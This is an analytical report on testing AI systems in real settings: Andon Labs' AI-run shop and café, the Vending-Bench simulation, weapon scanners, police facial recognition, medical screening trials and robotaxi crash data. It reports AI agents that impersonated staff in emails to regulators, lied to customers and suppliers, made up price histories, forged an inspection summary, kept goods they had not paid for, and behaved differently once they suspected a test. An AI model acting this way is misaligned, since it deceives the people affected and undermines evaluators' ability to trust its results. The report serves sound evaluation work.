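In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had written an attendance policy, forgot it, and acted only after a person told it to look the policy up. Headlines about an AI firing a worker therefore overstate its autonomy. The logs are better evidence of a memory failure, and an agent that forgets its rules may also apply them unevenly.

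Little information is available about the shop's finances. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Luna had spent about $13,000 by late April. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which Andon's founders thought unlikely. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes significant financial losses, but an AI wrote the entry, so it adds little evidence beyond the founders' doubts.

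It is also hard to establish how much of the work Luna does alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on Andon Market's website, responds to a request for logs of human and AI decisions. It states that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consults its "Board" when stuck. Andon's earlier agents made up tools and colleagues, so an agent's own account can't settle the question, but a list of every human intervention would.

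### The Stockholm café

Andon opened a café in Stockholm in the same month, with human baristas and an agent called Mona as manager. Mona ran on Google's Gemini, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's post about the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

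Mistakes that affected people outside the café were more serious. Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit by sending the police a sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

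The "boom" in that title refers to two weeks of sales, not profit, totaling 44,000 Swedish kronor. In May, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported sales of more than $5,700 since mid-April, with less than $5,000 of the original budget remaining. Some customers had presumably come to see a café run by an AI, so these sales may be a poor guide to what a second or third such café would sell.

### Who bears the cost

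Andon has taken some steps to protect its employees. The staff of the San Francisco shop work for Andon itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so a bad decision by Luna can't leave them unpaid. Lichtenberg reports that the Stockholm café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, but Pulse's *Inside the Stockholm Cafe Managed Entirely by Gemini* describes baristas there receiving messages from Mona at all hours. In San Francisco, one employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job they had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity".

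Applicants, suppliers and officials have less protection than staff and customers. The baristas know that their manager is an AI, and a screen in the café describes the experiment to customers. But the applicants whom Luna didn't inform couldn't agree to take part in a test, and neither could the police officers who handled Mona's sketch. Willison objects to experiments that take up such people's time, and the objection seems right. Hanna Petersson of Andon told AFP, in a report carried by The Express Tribune (2026), that the company wants to see which ethical questions arise before AI employers become common. That is a good reason to run the trial, but it doesn't justify involving people who don't know about it.

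A simple remedy is for a person to approve every message to an outsider. Andon did this in 2025, when a reviewer stopped the email to MIT. The trial would lose little evidence, because a blocked email still shows what the agent intended to send, and only the outsider's reaction would be missing.

### Vending-Bench

Andon built a simulated vending machine before it installed any real ones. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but that every model had some runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got caught in loops of increasingly frantic text from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

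In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, each model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol followed with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Differences further down the ranking are often too small to show which model is better. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, Claude Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but the stated uncertainties are $2,094 and $1,181.

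Some failures appear both in simulation and in the field. Vendo lost track of orders, as the simulated agents had, and recorded purchases it hadn't made. The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* recounts a simulated run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed the FBI about a cybercrime that hadn't happened. Claudius's emails to Anthropic's security team look like the same kind of failure. The original simulation therefore gave good reason to expect that agents would lose track of what they were doing over long periods.

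Other failures could only appear in a real setting. A simulated vending machine doesn't include staff to schedule, a kitchen that lacks a stove or a colleague with a copied Slack profile, and its designers probably wouldn't have included a law about onions. Most of these failures involve knowledge that any employee picks up on the job, or people who behave in ways the designers hadn't imagined.

The September simulations also showed misconduct towards suppliers, which is less prominent in the field reports. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories to bargain with suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. In the field reports, agents mostly lied to please customers. The simulated models are newer than those in the 2025 machines, so the difference could come from the models or from the setting. Real agents' correspondence with suppliers is worth checking for the same behaviour,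 because those suppliers would lose real money.

### Whether simulated rank predicts real results

Nobody has shown that the models that do best in Vending-Bench also run the best real businesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually made a profit in the simulation, while Sonnet 3.7, a later model from the same family, lost money in Anthropic's office. This suggests that a simulated profit doesn't guarantee a real one, but it isn't evidence about whether the two settings rank models the same way. The shop and the café don't provide that evidence either, because they are run by different models in different trades and countries.

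An agent's results in simulation may be a poor guide to its results in a real shop. The Vending-Bench simulation ranks models by their final balance, so a model can improve its rank by cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less than its predecessors. In a real shop, suppliers can stop delivering or go to court if an agent cheats them.

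A model may also recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details of the paper, such as the reference price that the simulator gives each product. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were test questions. It was partly right, since the test's description does warn of suppliers who cheat or go bankrupt. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale prices and came twelfth. That ranking may reflect how the model acts when it suspects a test more than its ability to run a shop.

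Recognizing a simulation could also make a model less scrupulous, if it treats its suppliers as characters in a game. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote of "in-game time", according to Claude World, but it is not known how much of its misconduct depended on recognizing the simulation. Field trials reduce this problem but don't remove it. Claudius noticed that parts of its setup were false, such as its "emails", which were really Slack messages. A model with information about Andon's shops might also guess that it is running one.

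The obvious way to test the simulated ranking is to put several models in charge of similar real machines and rotate the models among them in random order, so that none always gets the busiest office. With six models, the correlation between simulated and real ranks would have to reach about 0.89 to make chance an unlikely explanation. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has started a similar comparison with online businesses that AIs devise themselves. In early December 2026 it listed 15 businesses, with 12 sales and a loss of about $2,700 in total. It is too early to rank the agents, because the balances mostly show how much each one spent. One business had lost $18 without selling anything, while another had lost $177 and made four sales.

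### What one business can show

Lukas Petersson, Andon's chief executive and a co-author of the Vending-Bench paper, told Fortune, referring to the vending machine at Anthropic: "I don't actually think humans can do much better." That may be true, but no human manager has run a matching machine for comparison. The machine also had an unusual location and a captive group of well-paid customers, and a person might have made far more money there. Andon could easily arrange a control by having a person with the same budget and tools run one machine while an agent runs the one next to it, then having them swap machines.

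Comparisons over time are hard to interpret when several things change at once. Anthropic switched Claudius from Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 4.5 during the second phase and kept changing the software around it throughout, so readers can't tell from the shop's profits what the new model contributed. Changing only the model, and changing it back after a few weeks, would give a clearer answer.

Customers who know about an experiment can raise or lower its profits. Those at Anthropic spent months trying to trick Claudius, which ordinary customers would rarely do, and Andon concedes that such attempts make the test somewhat less realistic. The Stockholm café probably gains visitors from the publicity. It is therefore hard to use profits from such sites to predict those of an ordinary shop, but the successful tricks are still evidence of what a determined thief could achieve.

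Andon also has a commercial interest in the results. It runs the businesses, helps the agents, chooses the monitors and publishes the findings. Its business is building organisations that run without people, and Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a recruitment page, calls the Anthropic machine "a huge hit". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the San Francisco shop beyond marketing. Andon publishes embarrassing failures, which usually counts in a company's favour, but amusing ones may also be good publicity, since 120 eggs and no stove make a popular news story. An outside auditor should look in the logs for dull failures, such as late payments to suppliers.

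The unexpected failures are just as valuable despite these limitations. One forged inspection summary shows that an agent can forge one, regardless of what the customers knew or who owned the machine. Developers can then turn the failure into a test and run it thousands of times. Epoch AI describes Vending-Bench 2 as building on lessons from real deployments, with dishonest suppliers and deliveries that arrive late or not at all. Events at the shop and the café could also become tests, such as whether an agent tells a job applicant that it is an AI.

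## Trials in which people act on the system's output

Many AI systems only produce an alert or a score, which a guard, police officer or doctor must then act on, so the outcome depends on that person as well as on the tool. If a scanner detects 95% of weapons and the guards find 80% of the weapons it detects, together they stop only 76%. The tool can also change how people work. A guard who has searched hundreds of harmless bags may search the next one less carefully, and a doctor may look less closely at an X-ray that the software rates as safe. Evaluators therefore need to test the person and the tool together, under normal staffing and workload.

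### False alarms when the target is rare

Suppose one visitor in 10,000 carries a weapon. A scanner detects 95% of weapons and gives a false alarm for 4% of unarmed people. Among 10,000 visitors, the 9,999 unarmed people cause about 400 false alarms, and the armed person causes 0.95 real alarms on average. Only about one alarm in 420 is real. If p is the share of people who carry a weapon, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

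pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Better detection would barely change this result. Even if the scanner detected every weapon, only about one alarm in 400 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 4% to about one in 10,500. The rarity of weapons matters just as much. If one visitor in 100 were armed, 19% of the original scanner's alarms would be real.

A guard who carries out 100 searches per shift would find a weapon about once every four shifts, even if every search were perfect. Missed weapons are harder to count, because an armed person who sets off no alarm walks in unnoticed. To measure detection, evaluators can send testers through with disabled weapons at random times, without warning the guards. By the zero-event rule, 60 tests without a miss would rule out a miss rate above 5%.

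### New York's subway scanners

In July 2024 New York began a 30-day trial of Evolv weapon scanners at 20 subway stations. According to CBS News, the police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* notes that the police statement was four sentences long. The statement left out how long each screening took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused a search.

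The false alarm rate of 4.29% is the most useful result. The subway carries more than three million riders on a typical weekday, so scanning all of them at that rate would produce about 130,000 false alarms a day.

The scanners found no guns, but this is almost no evidence of how well they detect them. If one rider in 10,000 had a gun, even a perfect scanner would have had a 76% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. ArcaMax gives a pace of about 91 scans a day. At that pace, and with the same share of riders armed, it would take 18 years to scan 60 armed riders. Anyone with a gun could also have refused the search or used another entrance. If all 12 knives set off alarms, about one alarm in 11 found a knife, but the count of 12 doesn't separate illegal weapons from ordinary pocket knives.

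Adams had called the pilot "very impressive" before the police released these figures. In October the police were still evaluating the pilot and had not signed a contract with Evolv, and the city's Department of Investigation was looking into it. In November the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Evolv over unsupported claims about its scanners. The settlement allowed some schools to cancel their contracts.

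### How European police tested facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces in a camera feed with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The software scores how similar two faces are and alerts an officer if the score passes a threshold. The officer compares the images and decides whether to stop the person. A lower threshold finds more people on the watchlist but also flags more people who aren't on it.

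Yeung and Li, in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, compare police trials in four places between 2016 and 2020.

| Place | People on the watchlist | Scale | Evidence on missed faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Mostly people the police wanted to find | Ten deployments, about 18,260 faces | None |
| South Wales | Mostly people the police wanted to find | 69 deployments | None |
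| Berlin | Volunteers | 312 volunteers in the first phase | Yes, from transmitters they carried |
| Nice | Volunteers | Three days, eight volunteers for identity checks | Too little to give a reliable rate |

The Berlin and Nice trials tested whether the software could recognise a face in a real crowd, which Yeung and Li call functional performance. Berlin's volunteers carried transmitters, so the evaluators knew when a volunteer had passed a camera without triggering an alert. The London and South Wales trials tested operational effectiveness, meaning whether the technology helped officers find and arrest people. These trials couldn't measure the detection rate because nobody knew how many wanted people had walked past unrecognised.

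Officials sometimes claimed more than the results supported. Germany's interior ministry announced 80% accuracy in Berlin, while Yeung and Li cite success rates between 12% and 65.8%. Nice declared its trial a success, but even if the software had recognised all eight volunteers, that would not have ruled out a miss rate of three in ten.

Researchers from the University of Essex observed six of the London deployments, in which the software produced 42 matches. Officers judged 26 credible enough to act on, but identity checks confirmed only eight. The officers filtered out some of the false matches but still tried to stop many of the wrong people. The researchers also observed a "presumption of intervention": officers tended to act on an alert unless something clearly ruled it out. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that the Metropolitan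 Police attacked these findings, although it had commissioned the research.

Yeung and Li question whether London's facial recognition deployments should be called trials, since they led to nine real arrests. The police did not set a threshold for success in advance. The watchlist ranged from 42 to 2,401 people, so the deployments are hard to compare. Many officers waited near the cameras to respond to alerts, and ordinary policing could rarely spare that many. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, still concluded that the technology would be an effective policing tool. The Metropolitan Police adopted it permanently in January 2020 without referring to the trial results.

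Yeung and Li worry that such police trials are "show trials" that make a controversial technology seem normal, though they welcome the attempt by police to gather their own evidence instead of relying on vendors' claims. A trial that can't produce a negative result is weak support for adopting a technology.

### Two accuracy tests that disagree

The most recent independent tests examined software from Corsight, which Essex Police uses. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras among ordinary pedestrians in 2022. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised volunteers on the watchlist 89% of the time. With 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, it gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 passes by people who weren't on it. With 1,800 photographs,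 the rate was one in 57,000.

The NPL extrapolated both false alert rates from a test with 180,000 photographs, in which only three volunteers received false alerts. It divided the rate from that test by 10 to get one and by 100 to get the other. Because so few people were affected, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the published ones to nearly three times as high.

A University of Cambridge study sent 188 actors past cameras that Essex Police was using in Chelmsford. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the software identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist at the same threshold.

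Several differences in the test conditions could explain the gap. The NPL's volunteers had high-quality photographs on the watchlist, walked past in bright weather and were told not to look down at their phones. Even under those conditions, recognition ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. The Cambridge figure is probably the better guide to how many people the Essex cameras missed, because it comes from the force's own cameras and locations.

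The studies also reached different conclusions about ethnicity. In the NPL test, the software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the Cambridge test, it was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people it misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the participants. By chance, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time, so this is suggestive but weak evidence.

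Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge results. According to its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force then consulted the police's chief scientific adviser, who advised against a threshold below 50 or above 55. The NPL had found that, at a threshold of 50 with 18,000 photographs, false alerts differed significantly between groups and exceeded one per 1,000 passes in the worst-affected group. The force kept its threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026.

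### Usage figures

Police forces now report far fewer false alerts than the Essex researchers saw in London.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Metropolitan Police, fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| Western Australia Police, five months to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 122 |
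| Essex Police, 16 deployments in 2026 | 281,344 | 0 | 44 |
| British Transport Police, London stations, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Immigration Enforcement, Holyhead port, November 2025 | About 7,500 | 0 | 1 |

Police forces usually divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned. In Western Australia's trial, that gives an error rate of 0.00065%, which Civil Liberties Australia disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) reports that 3.08% of the trial's 292 alerts were wrong. Both figures are correct. The first is the chance that a passer-by triggers a false alert, and the second is the chance that an alert is wrong, which is what an officer needs to know. Critics of London's early system used the second measure when they called it 81% inaccurate, although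 it had falsely flagged only a tiny share of the crowd.

Location also affects how often alerts are right. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from a campaign group that opposes the technology, reports that the station cameras produced only one alert, which was false. The false alert rate per face was nevertheless lower than in Western Australia. British Transport Police later extended the pilot to November and to Underground stations, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026). The force had set out to evaluate effectiveness, public safety and the public's response, according to its website. Without a stated minimum number of correct alerts, an outsider can't tell whether the first months counted as a failure.

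Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that the Holyhead trial had a target of at most one false alert per 1,000 faces. The software produced no false alerts in 7,500 faces, which excludes rates above one in 2,500 by the zero-event rule. It therefore met its target, but the trial was far too small to show that its false-alert rate matches those in larger deployments.

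None of these counts includes people the software missed. The deployments listed by Essex Police produced 145 alerts, all correct by the force's count. If the software still recognises only about half of the people on the watchlist who walk past, it missed roughly another 145. One deployment had an "incorrect intervention" but no incorrect alerts. That could be a clerical error, or officers could have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert.

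The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests in a year to the technology. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in that period were Black. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. A small sample makes the size of a disparity uncertain, but it doesn't show that there is none. Even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, chance would produce at least eight out of ten only about 1% of the time. The watchlist's ethnic makeup could explain some of the imbalance, because it affects who gets false alerts.

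Officers' checks are supposed to catch false matches before they harm anyone. In November 2026, inspectors reported on how British police use facial recognition to search stored photographs, which is different from live scanning. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead requiring further enquiries. Wilding and Booth describe how, after such a search, police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away in a city he had never visited. An accuracy test of the software alone would count this as one false match, but the arrest also required officers to act on it.

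### Testing on the public

People who walk past a police camera rarely have a chance to consent. In the first London trials, pedestrians had no way to avoid the cameras. Some officers treated avoidance as suspicious, although those at one site had been briefed that avoidance alone was not. One man covered his face and was fined for disorderly behaviour. Five plain-clothes officers stopped a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform and led him into a side street by the wrists before they realised that the match was wrong.

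Using volunteers reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Berlin's volunteers agreed to take part, but the cameras also scanned other passengers, who could choose another route only if they noticed the signs on the floor. Critics also objected that the volunteers did not know their transmitters recorded speed and temperature.

A deployment can also break the law while the police are still learning whether the system works. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over where to use it and whom to put on watchlists. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports that the force more recently won a court challenge to its own use. The ruling makes the force's deployments lawful but doesn't establish whether they are good experiments.

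Yeung and Li propose a sequence similar to drug testing: laboratory tests, field tests with volunteers, supervised trials in real use, and monitoring after adoption. They would require a legal assessment before any trial on the public. This order seems sensible because tests with volunteers can reveal a poor detection rate before anyone is at risk of being wrongly stopped. The NPL also avoided having to scan another crowd by testing Corsight's software on video that the police had recorded to evaluate a competitor's product.

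### Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand

Medical researchers have more experience of testing people and software together. An early example is a Google system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In laboratory tests, it detected over 90% of diseased eyes (its sensitivity) and cleared over 90% of healthy ones (its specificity).

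*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of nurses using the system in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses often photographed patients' eyes in rooms that weren't dark enough, and the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. The rules required nurses to refer those patients to an eye specialist, which could mean a long trip and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. Slow internet connections delayed results. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and the staff screened about 100 patients instead of 200. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared it would cause the patients needless trouble.

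A test on stored photographs would show none of this, especially if the researchers had already removed the blurred ones. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), a later study at nine Thai sites, found that the system graded images accurately, with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for disease that threatens sight. Even so, 31.5% of the 7,651 patients were referred, for reasons that included poor images and weak eyesight as well as disease. A health service planning to use the tool would need to know the referral rate as well as the accuracy, because specialists have to see everyone who is referred.

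### The MASAI trial of breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, compared radiologists who used AI software with radiologists who didn't. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups between 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and for scores of 8 or more they also saw marks on suspicious areas. A radiologist always made the final decision.

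Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the MASAI trial*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report the main results:

| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
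| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings. About three in ten of the women they called back had cancer, while only one in 420 of the hypothetical weapon scanner's alarms was real. The rates differ mainly because breast cancer is some 60 times as common among women at screening as weapons are in that example.

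Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers isn't necessarily better. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. These include cancers that radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly. If the extra detections were mostly dangerous cancers caught early, there should be fewer interval cancers.

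Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues aimed to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, and the trial met that test, but it doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The AI group's higher sensitivity doesn't show that the extra detections helped, since finding harmless tumours would also raise sensitivity. The trial gives good evidence that one radiologist with this software can safely replace two for most mammograms, but it hasn't shown that AI support reduces deaths among women screened.

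The result also applies only to the arrangement of software and staff that was tested. A hospital that let the software dismiss low-risk mammograms without a radiologist would be using a different arrangement. A later section covers how medical device rules use such evidence.

### Novices with chatbots in a biology laboratory

MASAI tested whether AI helps experts do their jobs, but developers also want to know whether it helps untrained people do something dangerous. Chatbots score well on written biology tests, but a person with good instructions can still fail at the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants worked through tasks that model the steps for making a virus from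 a known genetic sequence.

A random draw gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training with language models before the draw. The participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not, because couriers mixed samples from both groups and labelled them with codes.

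Four people with AI access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference is not statistically significant, and the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access could therefore have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rate without AI was 6.6%. By the formula for comparing two success rates, a trial with that rate would need about 320 people per group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

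Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the team added an analysis that combined all the tasks, and estimated from it that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

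The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific genetic sequences or materials, and novices may not have recognised the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps.

These results are evidence against a large benefit from mid-2025 models for novices in this setting. They are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which may make fewer errors, and about people with more practice at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The tasks were separate and partly simplified, and the laboratory supplied the equipment, so completing them all would not show that a participant could carry out such a project alone. The most useful next step would be to repeat the trial with current models and more participants, keeping the tasks and scoring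 the same.

### What randomisation adds

Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody has measured. If their results differ, the cause is either the tool or chance, and researchers can calculate how likely such a difference would be by chance alone. If Swedish women had chosen whether to have AI support, those with a family history of cancer might have chosen it more often, and the software would have appeared to find more cancers.

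The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier. This comparison can't show that the cameras caused the fall, because crime might have fallen anyway. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* notes that the police chose Croydon partly for its high crime rate, and crime tends to fall in places chosen when it is at a peak, even without intervention. In Essex, Cambridge researchers found that live facial recognition had no noticeable effect on crime, according to Big Brother Watch.

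Police testing face-scanning cameras can't randomise individual pedestrians, because everyone on the street passes the same camera. They could instead list 60 suitable combinations of place and day, deploy the cameras in a random half, and compare crime between the two halves. The trial would have only 60 units to compare, even if the cameras scanned many thousands of faces, so it could detect only a large effect. It could also mislead if offenders moved to the next street.

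Randomised trials are impractical for the rarest harms. A trial that compared shootings in subway stations with and without scanners would need far more stations than any city has. Randomised trials can also be too slow. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and reported interval cancers in 2026, by which time a developer may have replaced the software several times. For a tool that changes every few months, a hospital could randomise continuously, assigning a small share of patients to the older version after each update.

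Evaluators can answer some questions without random groups. They can measure a scanner's detection rate with testers carrying disabled weapons, or a camera's with actors on a watchlist, because they already know whom the system should flag. Randomisation is most valuable when the question is whether people would have fared better without the tool.

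## Fleet records compared with human drivers

Nobody has randomly assigned car trips to robotaxis and human drivers, so researchers compare their crash rates using records of ordinary driving. They divide a fleet's crashes by its miles and do the same for people driving in the same cities. The sources for these figures define a crash in different ways, so most of the effort goes into making the rates comparable.

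### Where the numbers come from

Data on robotaxi crashes come from the reports that companies have had to file under NHTSA's Standing General Order since 2021. The order applies if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. At first it covered any physical contact, and one report describes a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 added minimum amounts of property damage, similar to those for police reports. A company's reported crash count could therefore have fallen that summer without any change in how its cars drove.

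California's disengagement reports include mileage, but they are of little use for judging a service that already carries passengers without a driver, because those cars have nobody on board to take over. Lin and colleagues point out that the reports also omit testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation, and that different rules have applied to testing and to commercial service.

Data on human drivers' crashes comes from state databases of police reports. Drivers in California and Texas generally have to report a crash that injures someone or causes more than $1,000 of damage, while Arizona's damage threshold was $300. Many drivers don't report these crashes, often because they fear higher insurance premiums. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute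 for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers. Robotaxi companies risk penalties if they leave a crash out, so comparing raw counts makes their cars look much worse than they are.

The Federal Highway Administration estimates how many miles people drive in each urban area. No federal rule requires robotaxi companies to publish their mileage, though Waymo does so voluntarily.

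Insurance claims are an alternative to police data. Jang's paper on insurance pricing summarises a study of Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re led with Waymo. The study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Outsiders can't easily repeat it because insurers don't publish their claims records.

In January 2024, researchers from universities, insurers and the industry met to agree on how to make these comparisons. IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024) describes the resulting RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which makes fifteen recommendations on validity, transparency and interpretation. The International Organization for Standardization is developing a standard that draws on it. Staff from IIHS and Waymo helped write the checklist, so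 their later studies are easier to compare but not entirely independent of each other.

Comparisons between fleets and human drivers often confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fleet's rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look nearly 80% worse if its rate were compared with the 1.9 figure.

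The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. An improvement from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash looks as large as one from 250,000 to 500,000, but the first removes a quarter of the crashes and the second removes half.

### How IIHS counted crashes

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS carried out the main study from outside the robotaxi industry, *Rise of the machines*. They began with every federal report from July 2021 to December 2024 on cars capable of driving themselves.

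| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports filed by all companies | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after merging repeat reports | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation on | 738 |
| Crashes with a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo's cars | 89 |
| Of these, crashes in driverless operation | 64 |

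Many incidents had several reports because companies sent updates or two companies had to report the same event. General Motors, for example, filed its own report on every incident involving Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned. The next step removed incidents in places such as parking garages, incidents with a person driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

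The hardest step was deciding which of the 736 remaining crashes to compare with police records. The researchers read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They disregarded damage to expensive sensors, because a light tap can break a sensor that an ordinary car doesn't have. A deployed airbag always made a crash reportable. A crash usually didn't count as reportable if someone complained of pain but left the scene. A rating stood if at least two of the three researchers agreed on it, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They rated 80 crashes as reportable, 79 as "maybe" and 577 as not reportable, and counted the maybes as reportable.

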